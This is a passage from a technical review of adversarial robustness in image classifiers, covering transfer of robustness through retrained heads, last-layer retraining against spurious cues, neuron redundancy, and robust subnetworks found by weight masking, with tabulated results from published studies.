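In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) took adversarially trained CIFAR networks, reset the last few blocks of layers and retrained those blocks on clean images. Retraining only the last block didn't reduce accuracy under PGD attacks, but accuracy dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks. The robustness of these networks therefore lies mostly in the feature map, and a head trained on clean images preserves it.

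They then trained ordinary heads for new tasks. The table compares frozen features from standard and adversarially trained networks, using 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, or 5/255 for the ImageNet networks:

| Features from → new task | Standard: clean | Standard: PGD | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 83.05% | 0.00% | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 49.66% | 0.00% | 41.59% | 11.63% |
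| Half of CIFAR-100's classes → other half | 71.44% | 0.00% | 58.48% | 15.86% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 90.49% | 0.01% | 88.33% | 22.66% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 72.84% | 0.05% | 68.88% | 15.21% |

With standard features, the ordinary head has essentially no robustness on any task. With adversarially trained features, it has some, even for classes the network never saw, but its clean accuracy is 2 to 13 points lower. Much of the robustness is lost in the transfer. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 itself had 53.11% accuracy under the same attack, compared with 22.66% for the head on ImageNet features.

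Shafahi and colleagues also tried nonlinear heads on standard ImageNet features. A head with five hidden layers appeared to raise CIFAR-100 accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 6.61%, but the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose loss doesn't saturate when the network is very confident, brought it back to 0.00%. A deeper head can therefore make PGD fail more often without being any more robust. These heads were trained only on clean images, so the result doesn't rule out a nonlinear head that uses the same features robustly.

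Fine-tuning a whole network can preserve as much robustness as freezing its layers. Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned a robust network from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 on clean images, penalizing the distance between its penultimate-layer vector and the original network's. With almost no penalty, accuracy was 89.07% on clean images and 0.61% under PGD. With a stronger penalty, it was 79.35% and 17.61%, which is as robust as the frozen version and seven points more accurate on clean images. The frozen features evidently lacked some information that the network could add without becoming less robust.

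### Adversarially trained heads

An ordinary head may fail on standard features simply because it puts its weight in the wrong places. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, tested this by training the head adversarially, with seven steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. They used two kinds of vision transformer, ViT and Swin, that other researchers had pretrained on ImageNet, either in the ordinary way or adversarially at 4/255. The table gives accuracy on clean images and then under ten steps of PGD at 8/255:

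| Network and task | Standard features, adversarial head | Robust features, ordinary head | Robust features, adversarial head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 52.99% / 0.21% | 89.57% / 19.87% | 84.42% / 35.81% |
| ViT, Caltech256 | 53.80% / 0.50% | 82.85% / 32.72% | 79.35% / 48.22% |
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 42.13% / 1.62% | 90.33% / 21.91% | 84.16% / 37.30% |
| Swin, Caltech256 | 25.92% / 0.60% | 85.01% / 47.10% | 81.79% / 54.47% |

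Adversarially training the head on standard features achieves almost nothing, and more pretraining data doesn't help. With features from CLIP, which was trained on a far larger set of images and captions, the adversarially trained head scored 74.88% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.00% under attack. Adversarially fine-tuning all the layers of the same standard ViT gave 87.91% on clean images and 50.45% under attack, so robustness was possible on this task but required new features.

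The figure of 0.21% is also weak evidence that no linear head could be more robust. A head with all its weights at zero would give every image the same label and score 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack. Training didn't find the most robust linear head because it minimizes cross-entropy, which can be lower for a head that usually ranks the correct class second than for one that ignores the image. Still, nothing in these results suggests that a linear head on a standard layer's features can be both accurate and robust at this budget.

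The last two columns of the table use the same frozen features and differ only in how the linear classifier weights them. Changing the weights raises accuracy under attack by 7 to 16 points and lowers accuracy on clean images by 3 to 6 points. So even in an adversarially trained layer, some combinations of features are more robust than others, and ordinary training leads the classifier to use some of the more fragile ones. Hua and colleagues argue that adversarial linear probing works mainly by preserving the robustness from pretraining. Their explanation fits Swin on Caltech256 better than it fits CIFAR-10, because adversarial training of the head accounts for 14% of the final robustness in the first case and over 40% in the second.

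PGD overestimates the robustness of these heads. On CIFAR-10, the Swin network with an adversarial head had 37.30% accuracy under PGD but 26.6% under AutoAttack, while a fully fine-tuned network fell only from 59.12% to 54.9%. The attack budget had a larger effect. On Stanford Dogs, the same kind of head had 73.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, the budget used in pretraining, but 30.9% at 8/255.

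Hua and colleagues then used the adversarial head as the starting point for adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network. This gave an average accuracy under AutoAttack of 57.0% over five datasets, compared with 48.3% when starting from a random head. Most of the gain came from Stanford Dogs, where accuracy rose from 42.5% to 73.5%. But the head had already achieved 73.5% on frozen features, with the same clean accuracy, so fine-tuning apparently added nothing on that dataset. The gain on CIFAR-10 was 1.4 points.

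*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) replaced PGD with single-step attacks in both stages of this method. Training with PGD took 4.2 times as long, and the switch to single-step attacks lowered robustness by 0.08 points at ε = 4/255 and 1.22 points at 8/255. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets. Only five had adversarial pretraining, but such networks took the top three places when only the head was trained. With full fine-tuning, the best of them came ninth. The best fully fine-tuned network, a convolutional one with standard pretraining, averaged 66% over clean, corrupted and attacked images, compared with about 43% for the best head on frozen features.

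### How far the feature vector moves

A head can fail because the features move too far or because it separates the classes by too little. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, put the two together. If the network assigns image x to class y, no attack within the budget can change the label as long as

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ min over j ≠ y of (score of y − score of j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖

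for every allowed δ. Here W_y is the head's weight vector for class y, and all the lengths are Euclidean. If "truck" leads "frog" by 3 and their weight vectors differ by a length of 1.5, the feature vector can move by up to 2 in any direction without "frog" overtaking "truck". This is the counterpart for a whole layer of Suri and Evans's Δ, which allows only one neuron to move.

The condition guarantees robustness when it holds, but an image that fails it may still be classified robustly, since the vector may move in a direction that the head ignores. Hardly any CIFAR-10 test images met the condition with ImageNet features. A related bound on the increase in loss under attack was 12 to 55 times the increase that Nern and colleagues measured. Most of the movement an attacker can cause in these layers therefore does little harm to the classifier. The information limit of Zhu and colleagues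 instead sets an upper bound on the robust accuracy of every possible head.

Nern and colleagues also found that penalizing large weights in the head reduced the increase in loss, from 0.74 to 0.46 in one case. This alone doesn't show that the predictions became more robust, because halving every weight also makes the loss less sensitive without changing any prediction or either side of the condition above.

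*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why robustness from pretraining can carry over to a head trained on clean data. It assumes that images are sparse combinations of hidden features. Ordinary pretraining can then produce neurons that mix many of these features, and a head trained on top of them isn't robust. If adversarial pretraining instead makes each neuron respond to a single hidden feature, the robustness carries over to the head. This agrees with the toy models of superposition, but the proof covers only data that fit the paper's simple sparse model.

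### Retraining the head to ignore a background

Retraining the last layer works on standard networks when the problem is a spurious cue, one that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, waterbirds appear on water and landbirds on land. A standard ResNet-50 was 98.1% accurate on average but 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

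Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced data.
2. Discard the head and freeze the rest.
3. Train a new head on a small held-out set in which all the combinations are equally common, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.

This raised the worst accuracy on Waterbirds to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of a leading method that retrains the whole network. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and the cue is gender, the worst accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets.

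Even a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background learned the features needed to recognize birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its worst-group accuracy was 94%, compared with 38.4% on the original images. They conclude that the low accuracy on the original images came from the weights the network gave these features.

This conclusion doesn't extend to small worst-case perturbations. A new background mainly changes the features that respond to backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues found that an image's class scores are close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so a head can ignore the background's contribution and keep the bird's. But an attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the new head and can change whichever features that head relies on.

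Suppose a layer has one unit, x₂, that responds to the bird and another that responds to the background. Training the head on balanced data teaches it to ignore the background, and it then classifies 84% of images correctly in every group. An ℓ2 attack with budget 0.5 still reduces its accuracy to almost zero, because x₂ is fragile. Adversarial linear probing trains the head on attacked images with correct labels, which are the equivalent of a balanced dataset for attacks. Hua and colleagues showed that this method fails on standard features.

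Reweighting has limits even for ordinary cues such as shape. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the head of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on images with scrambled textures. On test images where shape and texture conflicted, this raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on the scrambled images gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested head retraining on medical data and found that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

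### A random fraction of the neurons

Linear heads also show how much a single neuron matters to its layer. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, trained heads on random subsets of penultimate neurons. They define a layer's diffused redundancy as

1 − (smallest fraction of neurons that keeps a share δ of the full layer's accuracy)

where the accuracy is an average over random subsets of that size, and δ is a tolerance such as 0.9, not a perturbation. They estimated it from five subsets per size.

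In a standard ResNet-50, a linear classifier using a random 20% of the 2,048 penultimate neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. To keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy, the classifier needed 10% of the neurons on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of pet breeds, 50% on CIFAR-100, and 80% on a dataset of 102 flower types. Different random subsets of the same size gave nearly the same accuracy.

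An adversarially trained ResNet-50 (ℓ2, ε = 3) was more redundant than the standard network on all four datasets. Nanda and colleagues also compared subsets of neurons using centered kernel alignment, which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two sets of features arrange the same images. In the adversarially trained network, a random 10% of the neurons scored above 0.9 against the full layer, and two random 10% subsets scored about 0.8 against each other. In the standard network, two random subsets scored about 0.8 only when each contained 20% of the neurons. This fits Tsilivis and Kempe's finding that adversarial training concentrates the kernel in fewer directions.

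A layer's redundancy depends on its width. When Nanda and colleagues retrained the ResNet-50 with only eight neurons in the penultimate layer, the head needed about 90% of them. In wide layers, random subsets of more than about 20% of the neurons did as well as the same number of leading principal components. These subsets also did better than random projections of the layer, which is some evidence that neurons aren't arbitrary axes.

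In a redundant layer, a neuron's usefulness doesn't measure how much accuracy the classifier would lose without it. Suppose each neuron equals y + 2n, with its own independent noise n. Each then has a usefulness of 0.45 and on its own classifies 69% of images correctly. The average of 20 such neurons classifies 98.7% correctly, and adding a twenty-first raises this to only 98.9%. This may be why Gonçalves and colleagues could remove the channels marked by A3 with almost no loss of accuracy, and why Suri and Evans could delete nearly half of a layer.

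As Nanda and colleagues dropped neurons, accuracy fell mainly on a few classes, so a neuron that seems dispensable for average accuracy may matter for one of those classes.

Redundancy on clean images doesn't protect against an attacker. Suppose one perturbation shifts every neuron in the example by 1.5 against the label. A single neuron is then right 40% of the time, but the average of 20 is right only 13%, because averaging reduces the independent noise but not the shared shift. Whether redundant neurons help depends on whether one perturbation can shift them all together, which their separate scores don't measure.

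Nanda and colleagues measured only clean accuracy. One could test the neuron scores directly by training adversarial heads on the 20% of neurons with the highest robust usefulness and on random sets of the same size. If both groups of heads performed equally well under attack, the scores would be of little help in choosing neurons, even if they described each neuron accurately.

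## Robust subnetworks found by masking weights

Unlike retraining the head, masking changes a network's features, but only by setting selected weights to zero. The remaining weights keep their existing values and form a subnetwork.

Researchers have found subnetworks that resist attack inside random networks and inside standard networks whose own accuracy under attack is 0%. The full networks may already have contained robust features without using them. But the search may have created those features, because a mask over millions of weights is itself trained.

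### How the search works

Let θ be the fixed weights and m a mask with one entry, 0 or 1, for each weight. An adversarial search solves

minimize over m: E[ max over δ of L(θ ⊙ m, x + δ, y) ]

with at most k entries of m equal to 1, where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. This is the adversarial training objective with the mask in place of the weights. An ordinary search leaves out the attack.

Gradient descent can't adjust zeros and ones directly. The usual method, edge-popup, gives every weight a real-valued score and repeats four steps:

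1. Keep the weights with the highest scores and set the rest to zero.
2. Run PGD against the resulting subnetwork.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for each score, treating the cut-off in the first step as if it passed the score through unchanged.
4. Update all the scores, including those of the zeroed weights.

Suppose two weights have scores of 0.30 and 0.28, and the mask keeps only the one with the higher score. If an update changes the scores to 0.29 and 0.30, the second weight replaces the first, though the values of the weights themselves have not changed.

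*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) uses another method, which learns a probability of keeping each weight and retains the weights whose probability is above 0.5. It targets spurious correlations rather than attacks.

### Masks over random weights

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, searched networks that nobody had trained. Within each layer, every weight was +c or −c at random. They kept the same share of weights in every layer and ran the search for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10, using seven-step PGD. The table compares two of their subnetworks with adversarially trained networks that keep all their weights, at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞:

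| Network | Weights kept | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 100% | 81.7% | 50.2% | 46.4% |
| ResNet-18, random weights | 20% | 79.3% | 48.1% | 42.6% |
| WideResNet-32, adversarially trained | 100% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 49.7% |
| WideResNet-32, random weights | 10% | 83.5% | 51.4% | 43.9% |

The masked networks come within about two points of the trained ones under PGD, and within four to six points under AutoAttack. With only 5% of the weights kept, the AutoAttack gap is less than one point for both architectures.

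On ImageNet, a subnetwork containing a quarter of the weights of a randomly initialized ResNet-101 reached 60.6% clean accuracy and 40.7% accuracy under PGD attack at ε = 2/255. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 with about as many weights reached 56.3% and 37.1%. Fu and colleagues describe their subnetworks as robust "without any model training", but this is true only of the weights, because the mask went through full adversarial training.

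Later tests of the method gave different results. In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) re-evaluated published pruning methods with AutoAttack. For a randomly initialized ResNet-18 with 10% of its weights kept, they measured 14.3% robust accuracy, where Fu and colleagues had reported 45.3%. But they say they couldn't reproduce the method's published CIFAR-10 results, and their subnetwork had only 60.9% clean accuracy, so the search for it had probably gone wrong before the attack began.

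Results in *Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks* by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) support that explanation. They ran the same public code on a ResNet-18 with 1% of the weights kept and measured 32.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, about twice the 15.2% that Piras and colleagues found at that sparsity.

Liu and colleagues then improved the method. They fixed every weight at +1 or −1 and kept a larger share of the weights in small layers. These are the AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-34:

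| Network | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, all weights | 43.3% |
| Adversarially trained, about 1% as many weights | 38.8% |
| Random weights, 1% kept, earlier method | 35.0% |
| Random weights, 1% kept, new method | 45.1% |

So weak attacks don't explain the robustness of masked random networks, at least on CIFAR-10. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the new method reached 33.0%, compared with 53.9% for the full adversarially trained network.

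The weights in these subnetworks differ only in their random signs, so all the learned information about image classes such as trucks and frogs is in the mask. *Parameter-Efficient Masking Networks* (2022) also learns masks over random weights that take only a few distinct values.

### Attacks on one subnetwork against another

If each search recovered the same robust features, an attack on one subnetwork should work well on the others. Fu and colleagues tested this with images that PGD had computed on other networks. Their ResNet-18 subnetwork with 20% of the weights, which scores 79.3% on clean images, had these accuracies:

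| Network the attack was computed on | Accuracy of the subnetwork |
|---|---|
| The subnetwork itself | 48.1% |
| A same-sized subnetwork of a different random network | 68.2% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 66.8% |
| Standard ResNet-18 | 79.2% |

Attacks also transferred poorly between subnetworks of different sizes from the same random network, which suggests that each search produces a different function. The evidence would be stronger with a measurement of transfer between two adversarially trained networks that differ only in their starting weights, since attacks may transfer just as poorly between those.

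The researchers used the low transfer to build a defense that picks one of six subnetworks at random for each prediction. Its accuracy on ResNet-18 was 63.9% under PGD and 51.9% under AutoAttack. They also adapted PGD to the defense by either averaging gradients over all six subnetworks or attacking their average prediction. Accuracy under these attacks was 57.6% and 59.1%, respectively. Since AutoAttack lowered accuracy further without being adapted, the adapted attacks must have missed many adversarial examples. A version of AutoAttack that averages over the six subnetworks would be a harder test.

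### Masks over trained weights

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) used masks to shrink robust networks in *HYDRA*. They train a network adversarially, learn the mask with the adversarial loss, and fine-tune the remaining weights. The scores that determine the mask start out proportional to the weights, so the search begins by favouring large ones. With 1% of a VGG-16's weights left, HYDRA reached 73.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 41.7% under PGD. Removing the smallest weights before fine-tuning gave 63.2% and 34.1%.

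Part of that advantage may come from how many weights each layer keeps. When Piras and colleagues removed the smallest weights but set each layer's share with a formula that takes little compute, accuracy under AutoAttack was only one to five points below HYDRA's.

A further experiment in the HYDRA paper bears more directly on what masks find. Sehwag and colleagues took trained VGG-16 networks, removed half the weights and did no fine-tuning. They searched once for clean accuracy and once for accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255:

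| Weights from | Full network: clean | Full network: PGD | Mask for clean accuracy: clean | Mask for robustness: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.0% | 0% | 95.0% | 43.5% |
| Adversarial training | 82.7% | 51.9% | 94.1% | 51.4% |

Zeroing half the weights of a standard network raised its accuracy under attack from 0% to 43.5%. The attack was fairly strong, with 50 steps and 10 restarts, but the paper gives no AutoAttack result for this subnetwork. On an adversarially trained VGG-16, AutoAttack lowered accuracy from 51.9% to 48.3%. A similar drop would leave the subnetwork at about 40%.

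Sehwag and colleagues conclude that robust subnetworks exist within non-robust networks. The second row makes it harder to interpret this as a discovery about features, because a mask on the adversarially trained network raised clean accuracy by more than 11 points, nearly to the level of standard training. With half the weights to choose from, the search moved either network most of the way towards the objective being optimized.

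Researchers have also searched for robust subnetworks in ordinary language models. *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) learns masks with an adversarial loss and proposes that the full model contains subnetworks that can be more robust at comparable accuracy. According to *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (2022), however, this hypothesis concerns subnetworks that are trained further, so their final robustness can't be credited to the mask alone.

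### What theory says a random network contains

Mathematicians have proved that a large enough random network contains, with high probability, a subnetwork that closely approximates any given smaller network. *Why Random Pruning Is All We Need to Start Sparse* (2022) explains that most of these proofs rely on sums of random numbers. For example, to approximate a weight of 0.35 using the numbers 0.62, −0.41, 0.18, 0.83 and −0.27, the mask can keep 0.62 and −0.27, which add up to 0.35. Five numbers have 32 subsets, and each extra number doubles the count. The random network therefore only needs to be larger than its target by a factor that grows logarithmically with the precision.

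The target can be an adversarially trained network. If the subnetwork approximates the target on every image, including attacked ones, it is robust wherever the target's lead over the other classes exceeds the approximation error. This requires no separate theorem about robustness.

But the target could equally be a fragile network, or one that classifies every frog as a truck. A large random network contains all of these in the same sense. The existence of a robust subnetwork therefore doesn't show which features the network had before the search.

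In *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness*, Craig, Andle and colleagues (2023) prove that if a subnetwork is robust in their sense and the later layers depend on it strongly enough, those layers are robust too. The proof assumes a robust subnetwork and doesn't explain how to obtain one.

### Did the mask find the features or create them?

Masking a weight changes the feature that a unit computes. For example, one unit in the earlier worked example computes x₁ + 10x₂. Setting the weight of 10 to zero makes the unit compute x₁ and raises its robust usefulness at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 from −1.23 to 0.35. The masked network has a robust feature that no unit in the original network computed. A 3 × 3 filter on one channel has nine weights and so 512 possible masks, most of which give a different feature.

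The search also has a great deal of freedom. Specifying which half of VGG-16's 15.3 million weights to keep takes about 15.3 million bits, while specifying the labels of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes only about 166,000 bits. Even a mask that keeps 1% of the weights takes about 1.2 million bits to specify.

The mask is trained, so it needs data. Sehwag and colleagues varied the number of images used in the search and found that a small number hardly helped, with gains beginning at around 5,000 images.

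One way to test whether a mask search finds a subnetwork the network had already learned or creates a new one is to repeat the search on random weights. If masks work equally well on random weights, their success doesn't depend on anything the trained network has learned. *Break It Down* (2023), which uses masks to look for subnetworks that perform parts of a task, includes this control.

Fu and colleagues compared the robustness of subnetworks found by masking standard-trained, random and adversarially trained weights. Masking standard-trained weights gave some robust subnetworks, but those from random weights were consistently more robust and more accurate. Those from adversarially trained weights were the most robust. If standard training left behind robust features that the network didn't use, standard-trained weights should have been a better starting point than random ones.

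The search settings may account for some of this difference. Sehwag and colleagues found that the starting scores matter a lot on trained weights. When they kept 10% of the weights in an adversarially trained VGG-16 and fine-tuned them, starting scores proportional to the weights gave 49.5% accuracy under PGD, compared with about 45% for random scores. A fair comparison would tune the search separately for each set of weights.

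Limiting the size of the mask is a second control. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021), which searches language models for linguistic knowledge, ties many weights to a single mask entry and plots accuracy against the number of bits in the mask. For robustness, the same plot could compare standard and random weights. If a mask of a few thousand bits made a standard network robust but not a random one, most of the robust classifier must already have been in the trained weights. If both needed millions of bits, most of the robust classifier would have come from the choice of mask.

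A third control is to remove whole units instead of single weights. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) shows that, in a shallow random network, choosing neurons is equivalent to learning with fixed random features, while choosing weights is strictly more powerful. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues failed to find subnetworks with decent robustness when the mask could remove only whole channels. *Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (2023) proves that masks built from whole filters can also approximate a target, but require a polynomially larger random network.

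The two kinds of mask are not sharply distinct. Liu and colleagues found that their weight masks had emptied about 40% of the channels in some layers, so a weight mask can also select units. Removing a unit from an early layer also changes the input to every later layer.

A mask leaves the remaining features unchanged only if it is applied to the penultimate layer. Such a mask multiplies each unit's weights in the head by 0 or 1, so it can't beat the best retrained head. When Hua and colleagues trained a head adversarially on standard ViT features, it scored 0.21% under attack on CIFAR-10. The masked VGG-16 scored 43.5%, although the architectures and training data differ. The gap most likely comes from the weights that HYDRA removed before the penultimate layer, which changed the features that reach the head.

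Scoring the units would directly test whether the search found existing robust features or made new ones. A researcher could correlate each penultimate unit's activations on clean images before and after masking the VGG-16, and measure the unit's robust usefulness both times. If the search found existing features, many units would keep nearly the same activations and would already have been robust in the full network. If the activations changed and robust usefulness rose with them, that would indicate that the mask made new features from the existing weights.

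## Two kinds of feature or a graded spectrum

Many of the methods described so far classify features as robust or non-robust and then act on that classification. Whether a network contains two kinds of feature depends on the distribution of its features' critical radii.

### What each view predicts

Suppose a layer has 100 useful features and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget. If there are two kinds of feature, 50 might have critical radii near 0.1 and 50 near 2. The same 50 features are then robust at budgets of 0.3, 0.5 and 1. If the radii are instead spread evenly from 0 to 2, 85 features are robust at 0.3, 75 at 0.5 and 50 at 1. When the radii are spread evenly, calling a feature robust means little without a stated budget.

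An experiment at a single budget can't distinguish the two layers. Both contain useful features that an attacker can reverse with a budget of 0.5, and the permuted-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues requires only that such features exist.

People who hold the two-kinds view often also claim that robust and non-robust features respond to different things in the image. For example, a robust feature might detect the shape of a dog, while a non-robust one might detect a statistical quirk of the dataset. This claim could be false even if the critical radii form two clusters, so it needs a separate test.

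### Entangled features

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of the patterns that robust features detect. It calls such features entangled. For example, the texture of a dog's nose could activate a non-robust feature and also be part of the larger pattern that a robust "dog" feature detects.

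The earlier example of a robust sum of 100 non-robust inputs shows how this can happen. The sum and the inputs all measure the same signal. If someone alters an image until its sum matches that of a truck, the change raises all 100 inputs, so a classifier that uses only one of them also gets evidence for "truck".

Springer and colleagues tested for this in CIFAR-10 networks. They first rebuilt the test set so that only the features of a chosen source network should predict the label. They followed the method Ilyas and colleagues used to build their "robust" training images, starting each image from a different, randomly chosen one. They did this for ten source networks, trained at ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 1.

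They then trained a classifier on adversarial images with permuted labels, made with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. This classifier should learn to associate non-robust features with the correct classes and robust features with the wrong ones. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the rebuilt images would contain only robust features, and the classifier would score below the 10% expected from guessing. A score above 10% would mean that its non-robust features respond to the patterns that robust features detect.

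The table gives accuracy in percent for this classifier, for a version trained with random targets, and for a standard and an adversarially trained network:

| Test images | Standard | Adversarially trained at 0.5 | Random targets | Permuted targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.1 | 86.5 | 46.8 | 21.9 |
| Rebuilt, source budget 0 | 58.3 | 9.9 | 38.8 | 31.8 |
| 1/256 | 77.3 | 10.0 | 35.1 | 15.8 |
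| 1/128 | 81.4 | 10.0 | 26.1 | 14.6 |
| 1/64 | 82.2 | 10.0 | 27.2 | 16.6 |
| 1/32 | 83.7 | 11.1 | 26.2 | 11.3 |
| 1/16 | 79.9 | 18.2 | 23.3 | 11.1 |
| 1/8 | 79.0 | 44.5 | 22.6 | 11.0 |
| 1/4 | 75.1 | 70.5 | 22.1 | 12.8 |
| 1/2 | 69.2 | 86.5 | 23.4 | 14.3 |
| 1 | 56.3 | 70.0 | 21.4 | 13.2 |

The highest score in the last column, 31.8%, comes from a source budget of 0, which means a standard network. Those images carry mostly non-robust features, which the classifier has learned correctly, so the score is not evidence of entanglement. Small source budgets have a similar problem, because a feature that survives an attack of 1/16 may still be reversible at 0.5, the budget used to train the classifier. Only the last two rows use source networks trained to withstand that budget, and their scores are 14.3% and 13.2%.

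These margins are too large to be sampling error, because a score near 10% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The classifier beats guessing by only 11.9 points on the original images, so a margin of 4.3 points is about a third of that advantage. Springer and colleagues regard the scores as a lower limit on the contribution of entangled features, because the robust features that the classifier learned backwards lower its accuracy.

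But the results come from one classifier, with no repeated training runs or error bars. The scores also drop from 16.6% to 11.3% between neighbouring source budgets, a larger change than the margins in question. A network that hardly responds to the rebuilt images also scores about 10%, as the adversarially trained network does in the upper rows. Counting how often the classifier gave the permuted label would show whether the robust features were pushing it toward the wrong answer. Without that count, the CIFAR-10 results make some overlap likely but don't show how large it is.

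The margins look larger on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where the permuted-target classifier scored between 21.8% and 24.4% for source budgets from 1/16 to 1. Springer and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 11.1%. However, dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes that they merged into nine. Unless they balanced the test set, a network could beat 11.1% just by predicting "dog" often enough.

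### Changing the budget gradually

The other columns give more direct evidence of whether there is a gap. If critical radii formed two clusters, source networks trained at any budget between the clusters would rely on the same robust features, so accuracy on their rebuilt images should stay level over that range.

The adversarially trained network's accuracy does not stay level as the source budget changes. It rises from 11.1% to 18.2%, 44.5%, 70.5% and 86.5% as the budget doubles from 1/32 to 1/2, then falls to 70.0% at a budget of 1. The standard network's accuracy is closer to level, staying between 79.0% and 83.7% from 1/128 to 1/8 before dropping to 56.3%.

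Both patterns may have another cause. In standard networks and those trained at small budgets, small changes to an image easily move the penultimate vector, so the rebuilt images stay close to the random starting image. An adversarially trained network responds mostly to that starting image and misclassifies the rebuilt one. The gradual rise may therefore reflect how visible the changes are as well as how many features the networks share.

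Springer and colleagues suggest that the accuracies fall because, as the training budget grows, a network begins to ignore even some features that are robust at smaller budgets. This explanation fits a continuous range. Their transfer attacks also worked best at an intermediate budget. Attacks computed on a network trained at a budget of about 1/16 fooled other standard networks more often than attacks computed on a standard network did, and the advantage was largest when the attack aimed for a particular wrong class.

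### Leakage of robust features

In experiments with random target labels, some of the accuracy can come from robust feature leakage, the traces of robust features that the attack adds to the images. Goh measured this leakage with ten linear features, whose robustness he could certify exactly. They were the class scores of an adversarially trained linear classifier on CIFAR-10. He trained another linear classifier on these features alone, using the adversarial images of Ilyas and colleagues. On ordinary images, it scored 23.5% after training with random targets and 6.81% after training with permuted targets.

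Goh compared the first result with an accuracy of 88%, but that figure matches the nine-class ImageNet result of Ilyas and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 network scored 63.3%. Guessing would score 10%, so the robust features account for 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter. This is still a weak lower bound, because nonlinear robust features could leak more.

The test for leakage gave a below-chance result on the dataset with permuted targets, so leakage can't explain the 43.7% accuracy that deep networks reached with the same dataset. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the permuted dataset partly to rule leakage out.

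Leakage also depends on the radius at which a feature counts as robust. Goh certified his features at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, but the attack that made the images had a budget of 0.5. A feature with a critical radius of 0.4 would count as robust in his analysis and non-robust in the original experiment. The below-chance score suggests that the attack didn't reverse these ten features as a group, although it could have reversed some of them.

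### Adversarial examples without features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, introduced the attack that Crawford and colleagues later used to build adversarial examples without useful features. He trained one network to attack and ten more that differed only in their random starting weights. His attack lowers the loss

L(f, x, target class) + average over the ten of L(fᵢ, x, true class)

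so it fools the first network f while the other ten keep giving the right answer. If all these networks use the same predictive features, the attack has to avoid them.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it fooled the first network 98.6% of the time. The same images made a newly trained network predict the target class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the permuted-label experiment:

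| Images used for training | True labels | Permuted labels |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on his images learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels, and learned nothing that helped them predict the true labels. Engstrom and colleagues accept the result and point out that when examples don't transfer to other networks, a new network trained on them doesn't learn useful features either.

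Nakkiran's second example is a dataset of images that are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels flipped. On a brightness scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier withstands any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.9. But after a ResNet-18 is trained to fit 99.9% of 10,000 such images, a perturbation of 0.01 changes its answer on almost every test image. The same network is robust after one epoch and becomes fragile later in training because it fits the flipped labels.

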